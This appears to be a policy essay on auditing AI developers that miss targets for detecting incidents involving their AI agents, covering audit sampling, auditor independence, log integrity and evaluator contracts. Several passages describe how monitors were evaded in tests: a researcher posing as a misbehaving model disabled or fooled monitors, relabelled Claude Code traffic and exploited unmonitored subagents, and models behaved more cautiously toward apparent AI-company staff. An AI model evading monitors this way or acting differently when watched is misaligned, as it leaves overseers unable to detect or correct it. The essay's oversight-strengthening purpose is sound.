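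Burnat and Davidson also simulate a firm that cuts the sample behind its figure from 1,000 to 100. The margin of error grows from about 3 to 10 percentage points, which is wide enough to hide the firm's exaggeration. More frequent audits don't help, but requiring a minimum sample size does. A developer that records only a few incidents a quarter can hide slow detection in much the same way, which is another reason to require a minimum number of planted tests.

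The firms in these simulations follow assigned tactics, have no profits to protect, and never learn, so we can't use the results to estimate how often real companies would cheat.

How many random audits are enough? Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, work this out for a different kind of audit, in which staff have to show an auditor that they understand research that AI did for them. If a quarter of all projects would fail, and the auditor picks 17 at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

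$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^{17} \approx 1 - 0.0075 = 0.9925.$$

Sixteen audits would give just under a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% of projects would fail, the auditor needs 90 audits to reach 99%, and 17 would find a failure only 58% of the time. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the auditor recognises every one. If the auditor overlooks half of them, the chance of finding one in 17 audits drops from 99% to about 90%.

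The same arithmetic applies to incident records. An auditor could pick 17 closed cases each quarter and check the onset, severity and time of recognition against the logs. A developer that had falsified 25% of its cases would almost certainly be caught. But if it had buried one incident among 1,000 alerts, the sample would include that alert only 1.7% of the time, and the penalty would have to be about $578 million to deter this. Random sampling is therefore good at exposing frequent falsification, but whistleblowers and victims are much more likely to expose a single cover-up.

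Some other details of the audits that Bodkin and colleagues describe would suit detection records too. Auditors prepare without telling the staff concerned and hold the meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, releases that depend on the work wait until it does. The company bears the consequences of a failure, and individuals face no discipline. This last rule addresses a problem that the model above omits. The engineer who enters an onset date doesn't pay the company's penalty and may care more about avoiding blame. No AI company has yet tried these audits.

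Random audits have another advantage, which is that hiding a miss no longer guarantees a quiet quarter. Let $u$ be the chance that auditors come anyway and don't find the hidden miss. Honest recording then pays when

$$P > \frac{A(1-q-u)}{q}.$$

With a 10% chance of discovery and a 30% chance of an audit that finds nothing, the required penalty falls from $90 million to $60 million. If auditors are always present, the developer pays most of the cost of an audit whatever it records, so even a small penalty makes honesty cheaper.

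### Watching past offenders more closely

Voluntary contracts are unlikely to include fines of $60 million. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an alternative. It tries to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules even though the EPA rarely pursued violators and its fines were small compared with the cost of complying. In Harrington's model, the regulator seldom inspects firms in good standing but watches known violators closely. Firms obey mainly to avoid joining the closely watched group.

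An AI contract could work the same way. Suppose a developer caught hiding a miss must accept a $10 million audit every quarter for two years. That adds up to $80 million, most of the $90 million needed when the chance of discovery is 10%, without a fine. Only hiding a miss should trigger these repeated audits, because triggering them for every recorded miss would give developers another reason not to record any. The threat is also much stronger if it is backed by law, since a developer could leave a voluntary contract.

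The evidence for this approach is fairly good. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated a model of how plants respond to the EPA's air pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face high fines and a special designation. They calculate that without this escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if fines stayed the same, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage constant. These figures depend on the model being right, since nobody has tested them by removing the escalation.

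Other work suggests caution about the size of the effect. Harrington assumed that firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known, and *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that his results may not hold otherwise. AI developers differ a great deal, and outsiders know little about their costs. In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), people moved between groups with different inspection rates and fines, but their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for the original puzzle, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

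### Loose targets and searches that never happen

Honest records are of little use if the target is so lax that nobody could miss it, so an outsider should approve the target. The developer knows far more than the outsider about what its monitoring can achieve, but results from planted tests and figures from other developers would help the outsider judge whether a target is too lax. The outsider should also avoid tightening the target every time the developer beats it, or the developer will learn not to beat it by much.

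Approval doesn't help with incidents the developer never looks for. For these, the auditor could schedule searches of old logs and treat a skipped search as a missed target. The searches needn't take too much work, given how quickly Anthropic's first search produced results. A late detection from a scheduled search could then lead to a short review, while an incident that a victim reported after the developer had skipped the search would lead to a full audit.

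## Who can carry out the audit, and who should choose and pay them

Whoever audits a late detection has to understand what the AI agents did, work out from the logs who saw which alert, and interview staff who may be worried about their jobs. Few organisations can do all of that. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that a role without one "can't be audited". METR and Redwood's investigators were well qualified to study OpenAI's agents, but an audit of the decision on 27 June would also have needed someone who had worked on call in a security team.

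### The candidates

| Candidates | What they know best | Main funding | Ties to AI developers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research) | How AI agents misbehave and how monitoring fails | Mostly donations | Friends and former colleagues at the companies, free use of models | Small teams |
| Specialists (SecureBio, Goodfire) | One subject each: biological misuse, or the inner workings of models | Grants for SecureBio, investors and customers for Goodfire | Anthropic has invested in Goodfire | Small teams |
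| Consulting firms (Accenture, Booz Allen) | Large computer systems and how organisations run them | Clients' fees | May use or sell a developer's products | Many staff, few experts on advanced models |
| Government institutes | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Taxes | Often need the developer's cooperation | Limited, since AI companies pay far more |
| Accounting and assurance firms | Checking records and controls | Fees from the companies they audit | May sell the same company other services | Many staff, few experts on advanced models |

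The research groups are the obvious choice for explaining why an agent misbehaved and why the monitors missed it, because it takes some expertise to see which findings matter. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a March test at Anthropic that produced two such findings. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

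Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to work for AI companies. An auditor who replays an incident from an employee's account may therefore see better behaviour than occurred in the original incident.

These groups also have to keep secrets, including details of gaps the developer hasn't fixed yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how attackers stole a key that gave METR access to a company's models and used it for three weeks. METR itself disclosed the theft and found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information. If METR noticed only at the end of the three weeks, it would have far exceeded the seven-day limit in the illustrative rule.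 A developer can reasonably ask about an auditor's detection times before giving it access.

The specialists suit particular cases. SecureBio would be a good choice to examine why Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months, but not to investigate a hacking incident. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, so it could check the kind of detector that OpenAI now runs on its models' internal activity.

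Accenture could easily send more people than all the research groups put together. But it has a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients too. Its head of AI complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen sells a competing service, but the complaint seems fair.

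Government institutes don't need the developers' money and are used to handling secrets. But METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a partner and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a government that took over these audits might rely on the same few specialists.

Accounting firms know how to establish whether a control was working on a given date. Without knowing much about the model, they could check whether on-call staff followed the procedure for an alert, but they would probably struggle to judge whether the alert was cause for concern.

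Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, but they would also benefit from a damning report and from any secrets they learned, which probably disqualifies them.

A mixed team makes the most sense, with one organisation responsible for the report. OpenAI already had part of such a team in August, when CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood were at work, but nobody outside the company had the job of combining their findings.

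### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from India. In the state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant picked its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement for two years. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, picked at random, under new rules:

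- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

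In Gujarat, some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The rules by themselves made a large difference, though much of the argument about AI evaluators concerns who they are and whom they know.

Illinois's yearly audit and the White House Accord both look uncomfortably like Gujarat's old system, because the developer hires the auditor.

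### Why the result is hard to carry over

Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks, because the plants got all three together. A reform that copied only central payment might achieve much less.

The back-checks worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but nobody can rerun the events of 27 June. A second auditor could still check part of an investigation, such as the timestamps, a random sample of transcripts or the results of planted tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are also the part of an AI audit most similar to the chimney measurements.

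Random assignment needs a list of auditors to draw from. Suppose six organisations are qualified, but the developer already hosts three of them as residents, a fourth has just hired one of the developer's engineers, and a fifth is busy. That leaves only one to assign.

The deeper difference is that AI companies mainly offer auditors access rather than money. METR doesn't take payment from developers, so paying it from a central pool would change little, but it does need them to give it access. After the OpenAI investigation, METR admitted it had worried that a harsh report might deter other developers from working with it. To remove that worry, whoever assigns the auditor would also need the power to make the developer grant access, and only a law can provide that.

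Gujarat's state regulator could also close a plant, so honest audit reports there were backed by stronger enforcement than reports on AI developers would be. Better audits of AI developers might make reports more truthful without improving what the companies do.

### Conditions for independence

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also say that AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find.

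In October, Anthropic said it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

A sensible rule needs both Anthropic's condition and the Forum's. Anthropic's covers a former employee of a developer who moves to an evaluator and keeps their shares. The Forum's covers a developer that buys a stake in an evaluator, although it isn't clear how large a stake counts as ownership. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire may well be too small to count, but OpenAI could still prefer not to let a company part-owned by a competitor look inside its models.

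"Significant" business is just as open to argument. Accenture would have a hard time passing this test at Anthropic if anybody applied it strictly.

The ban on payment that depends on findings is easy to write into a contract, but a developer can easily get around it by paying a flat fee and then rehiring only the lenient auditors, which is how the old system in Gujarat worked. The signatories seem to have anticipated this, since they also ask for funding that continues after an unfavourable report. Read literally, though, the ban would rule out the accuracy bonus that Duflo and colleagues used. It would be better to forbid only rewards for favourable findings.

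Reviewers have only recently gained editorial control. METR reviewed one part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses the veto and reports small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments, but no redactions or changed conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a company with a veto can also hide reviews it doesn't like.

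Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would get more work if developers accepted the conditions. Some of the conditions would also keep out large consulting firms that compete with those organisations. This is a reason to let somebody else enforce the conditions, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The Forum's list leaves out rotation and cooling-off periods, which financial auditors have had for decades. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step aside after five years, and a member of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client. Five years is too long for AI, because a developer could release several generations of models in that time. One or two years would be more sensible. Recruits who join an auditor from a developer should also have to wait before investigating their former teammates,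 though they could still tell the investigators which logs to ask for.

### Effective altruism and personal ties

Critics have criticized METR staff and other evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

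METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

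Two of these complaints concern opposite biases. Somebody who believes that AI could be catastrophic might judge a company too harshly, while somebody with friends there might be too kind. METR's published judgements don't clearly show either bias. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One public disagreement is weak evidence of independence, but it does show that METR will contradict a company that has provided desks for METR staff.

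Friendship may have more effect on which questions an auditor leaves unasked, and a published report won't reveal those. Disclosure helps, but less than recusal does. An auditor should step aside if a spouse, housemate or recent partner works for the developer or sits on its board, and should disclose if any of them is discussing such a post. METR's reply in the Christiano case is good, and nobody has shown that the marriage affected the findings, but a clear rule would have made the explanation unnecessary.

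The strongest of Gyges's three points is that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but the same is true of Accenture, whose contract gives it none. Replacing METR with people nobody at Anthropic had ever met wouldn't give the auditor any more authority.

### When the resident auditor missed it too

Suppose METR's team is still at Anthropic next June, when the company discovers that an agent has been copying data to an outside server since January. The METR team knows the systems and could start an audit that afternoon. But its members also failed to notice the copying for five months, and the audit should examine why. Like the monitoring team, they would be more comfortable concluding that nobody could have noticed it.

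They also have a reason to avoid finding such incidents. Searching old logs is the remedy for developers that are reluctant to find them, but the search might also embarrass the auditor.

If an incident went on for some time while a resident auditor was present, a different organisation should lead the audit. The resident auditors can hand over their notes, help the new auditors find records and answer questions as witnesses. The new auditors should decide whether the incident fell within the residents' remit, because a resident who missed it will be tempted to say it fell outside.

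In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had failed to catch the corrosion for years. The agency set up a task force to examine its own oversight as well as the operator's conduct, and its inspector general investigated separately.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, so a second team might already be on site, which would save time. But if both teams have the same donors and friends, they may go easy on each other. For this job, an accounting firm could be better than a research group, since the audit mostly has to establish what the resident evaluators looked at and when.

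### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a later company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI hasn't published the details.

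The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says it had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove that access. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking to the press or doing anything improper with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

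Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have privacy reasons for not explaining itself. The researchers' worst fears haven't come true so far. METR and Redwood published their test of OpenAI's monitoring three weeks later, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November.

The damage to future audits is the same whoever is right. An engineer who remembers letting an alert pass has now seen the company dismiss METR's main contact and has read two incompatible explanations. That engineer is safest saying very little. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation and call for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but they don't protect the staff. An audit contract could fill this gap by listing in advance what employees may tell the auditor. It could also require the company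 to give written reasons to a board committee and the auditor before disciplining anyone over those conversations.

### What an investigation costs and who should pay

METR estimated in October that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. The outside investigators' six days at OpenAI took about $400,000 in computing credits, excluding salaries. The higher figure isn't implausible, since OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time on its own inquiry, which experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) valued at $4 million to $15 million. That is 10 to 37 times the value of the outside investigators' credits.

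Donations can't cover many investigations at this price. The roughly $71 million that METR raised in six months would pay for seven, with nothing left for its other work. A year ago, METR (2025) thought that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, so a single rigorous investigation would cost as much as two of them.

METR can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. By contrast, AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing and plans pilot audits, lists several current and former employees of these companies among its donors, but no executives. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, no donor provides most of its funding.

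Free computing credits are harder to refuse. METR accepts them, and did so from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But a $10 million investigation that ran largely on the developer's credits would create the dependence that Anthropic's conditions are meant to prevent. The auditor should at least be able to buy computing power elsewhere if the developer stops supplying it.

The developers could afford to pay for all of this through a shared fund. Suppose six of them finance two $10 million investigations a year and twelve narrower ones at $500,000 each. That comes to $26 million, or about $4.3 million per developer, which is under 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois's audit requirement could cover, with revenue just above $500 million. Each developer would pay the same whether or not it missed its targets that year, so recording a miss would cost it less than if it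 had to pay for its own audit. Anthropic has said that it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying its evaluator directly.

Somebody has to run the fund and assign the auditors. Brundage suggests a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to check financial auditors. The new body could pay better than the government does, fine bad auditors, withdraw their accreditation and do the back-checks. Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit, and repeating part of their work is the most direct way to catch bad audits.

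No such body exists for AI yet, and creating one with real powers would take legislation. Until then, a developer's board could choose the auditor from a list that outsiders drew up, without involving the executives whose monitoring failed. The developer would still pay the auditor, so this is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. But the developer could agree to the list before any miss occurred, and choose at random from the auditors who were available and had no conflicts of interest.

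## What auditors must be able to see, and who controls their findings

Even an independent auditor can write a useless report if the developer hands over only a summary. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report solely on the company's internal version of that report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working this way can find a weak argument, but they would miss an alert that someone closed and never mentioned again.

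To explain a missed detection target, an auditor has to find out when the incident began, what signals there were, who saw them and why nobody acted. Each question needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| When did the incident begin? | Complete logs of what the agents did and which computers they contacted |
| What signals were there? | Every flag the monitors raised, and the monitors' settings at the time |
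| Who saw them? | The history of the alert queue, the on-call rota and staff messages |
| Why did nobody act? | Interviews, and the written procedures in force that day |

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to review how staff handled past flags and whether they acted quickly enough to prevent harm. They also suggest measuring how long agents' successful sandbox escapes go undetected, which is a detection time, although they don't set a target for it. Evaluators have had little practice reviewing how staff respond. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account of its first test inside Anthropic doesn't mention any assessment of how staff escalated and reviewed alerts.

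### Logs, alerts and the model

Logs have to be complete and tamper-evident. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries together. For each new entry $e_i$, the system calculates a fingerprint

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if a single character changes. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so altering an entry from 27 June would change every fingerprint after it. A developer with full control of the system could recalculate the whole chain, but not if it had already sent the latest fingerprint to the auditor every evening. The fingerprints tell the auditor nothing about the contents of the log, so the developer gives away no secrets by sending them.

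A chain protects only what the system recorded. Charnock and colleagues recount that in METR's test at Anthropic, the researcher found it "relatively simple" to change a setting so that traffic no longer registered as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The monitors also weren't covering calls by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. An auditor who checked only the Claude Code logs could have found them intact and still missed the relabelled traffic.

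The auditor therefore needs a second record to compare with the logs, and a record of computing use is an obvious candidate. Suppose the cluster's meters show that agents used 10,000 processor-hours in the week of an incident, while the logs account for 9,300. The auditor knows that about 7% of the activity is missing from the logs and can start looking for it. This won't work everywhere yet, because developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing use, as METR found.

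Auditors also need to see the alerts that never reached a person. Anthropic's second stage of monitoring discards most of what the first stage flags, so an auditor who saw only the final queue could conclude that the monitors had flagged nothing. Auditors need the monitors' old settings too, because the developer will probably have changed them by the time the audit starts.

Running the model helps auditors mainly when the monitoring software failed. They can give the model tasks like the original one and see whether the monitors notice what it does, instead of relying on transcripts from a single incident. If the software raised a correct alert and a person dismissed it, as on 27 June, running the model again would add little. Nobody knows at the start which kind of failure it was, so once the trigger is met, the developer should keep a copy of the model along with the logs and staff messages.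 METR and Redwood never got to run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Staff and their messages

Logs may not record why nobody acted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of OpenAI's new assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

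For a missed detection, I think Slack matters even more than Von Arx suggests. People on call usually ask for and give advice in a chat channel, and a message written at the time is better evidence than what its author remembers two months later. Auditors would only need to search the channels of the teams involved between the incident's onset and its recognition, which for OpenAI would mean the eight weeks from 26 May to 20 July. They should read these messages before the interviews so that they can ask about particular decisions.

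Interviews work only if staff feel able to talk. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three have a dispute with the company and can't know what everyone there feels. Still, an auditor would be unwise to treat a short, cautious interview at OpenAI as evidence that the employee had nothing to report.

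### Parity with the company's own staff

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer and the evaluators then don't have to negotiate a list of systems that will be out of date within months. Refusing access also becomes harder to justify, because the developer has already decided that some of its staff can safely see the material.

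But after a missed detection, auditors need more than the access one group of employees has. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. If a company took months to notice a break-in, its own understanding was incomplete. An auditor with the same access as the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage might never have heard of the message board, just as those leaders hadn't. The auditor needs the combined access of the monitoring, security and research teams, because one team may not have told the others something that explains the miss.

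Some requests will go beyond what the two sides agreed. Charnock and colleagues think the developer should grant these unless it has a specific reason not to, and should tell the evaluator the reason. If the developer objects that a file describes an unreleased model's design, for example, the auditor can offer to read the file on a locked computer, or to watch while an employee searches it. Saying only that a request is out of scope gives the auditor no specific concern to address, which is a particular problem if the developer wrote the scope.

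Slow answers can do as much damage as refusals, as METR and Redwood found when they received the full message board at the end of their first visit. A contract could treat a request as refused if the developer hasn't answered within two working days, so the delay appears in the report. It could also keep the audit open on any question where the developer withheld the evidence.

### How much assurance the audit needs

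*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how far an audit goes beyond taking the company's word. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take a good deal on trust. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the company as a whole. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. The paper treats AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

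An audit of a missed detection target needs to be at least AAL-2. The cause may be a staff rota or a warning that one team never passed to another, and an audit of only the monitoring software would miss both. The Hugging Face investigation was closer to AAL-1, because it lasted six days, focused on the agents and used data that OpenAI selected.

If the auditor suspects somebody has falsified the records, AAL-2 may not be enough. The auditor could then copy the disputed records directly from the developer's systems and compare them with records the developer doesn't control, such as the victim's server logs. That way, the whole audit needn't move up to AAL-4, which would be slow and expensive.

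### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the broader of the two current arrangements. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a separate task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
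- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Its terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
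- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of these terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Set separately for each task. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything more |
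| Talking to staff | Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as able to speak directly to employees | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable |
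| Explaining redactions | In its November assessment, METR could disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affected the conclusions |

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but concludes that the agreements don't provide the employee-like access Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a retreat. Transluce's description of its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's supports the criticism.

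OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. It is right about the standards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point. The lack of standards reasonably excuses a clumsy first contract, but it doesn't explain why an assessor should need permission before hearing from an employee who wants to talk.

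Two of OpenAI's terms would seriously weaken an audit of a missed detection. The first restricts what Transluce can publish about internal-only models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so under this term Transluce could have published almost nothing about them.

The other is a rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager said to ignore alerts from a certain test. If no message records this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI reasonably wants to keep one employee's mistaken recollection out of a public report, but the auditor could protect against such mistakes by asking a second witness and printing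 the company's reply next to the claim. Requiring confirmation gives the company under audit too much control over what the auditor can report about why nobody acted.

None of these terms requires either company to tell its evaluators when it misses a detection target. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably spot a miss themselves, if Anthropic sets such targets and keeps the figures where they can see them. METR is in a weaker position at OpenAI, where it can choose its own priorities and see records of misalignment monitoring, but only for one training run. The Hugging Face attack took place during a cybersecurity test, and a similar failure could easily happen outside that run.

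OpenAI could close part of this gap without a new kind of agreement. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises principles under which the company wants assessors to check its safety cases, including whether teams followed the conditions in them. If a safety case claimed that monitoring would recognise unauthorised access within 24 hours, a slower detection would disprove the claim, and the assessors reviewing it would have good grounds to ask why. They would still need a clause requiring OpenAI to tell them about the delay.

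### Why developers want limits

An auditor's laptop may hold a list of everything the monitors can't detect. Charnock and colleagues accept that sandbox settings and access controls are particularly sensitive, and they know of no embedded assessment that has examined them. Anthropic also wants to protect commercial information about its computing resources and training methods.

Besides vetting and cooling-off periods, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising what evaluators do on the developer's systems, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work and limiting what they can take away. These safeguards are sensible, and most are easier to apply on site. But if auditors must keep all their notes on company computers, the developer could read a draft finding before the interviews are finished, or cut off the auditor's access to it during a dispute. The auditor should have encrypted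 storage that the developer can keep in the building but can't open.

Developers also worry that a judge could order an auditor to hand over its notes. A victim suing over a break-in, for example, would want the notes on why staff let the test continue. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with earlier testers. A tester could disclose whatever the law or a court order required, but had to try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That seems fair, because it lets OpenAI object without letting it overrule the court.

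However, the clause covers only disclosures that the law requires. A tester who volunteered a concern to a regulator would need some other protection. An audit contract should expressly allow voluntary reports to regulators, or the auditor may have to choose between breaking the contract and staying silent about a danger to the public.

Fear of litigation can also tempt a company to run the whole investigation through its lawyers, since legal privilege may then keep the findings out of court and away from the public. A developer is entitled to legal advice after an incident, but the external audit should be done separately.

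### What the public gets to read

Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Evaluators have gained some control over what they publish. In 2025, OpenAI's testers needed its written approval before publishing. For METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report, the four companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Ten days after Nolan's article, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without a veto.

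Giving up a veto matters less if the company can still remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more than a risk report, including extensive internal data. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

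This is a real loss because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's choice between them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on auditors' judgement in this way while the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is young. She argues that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify, and that nobody can develop good standards from opaque verdicts.

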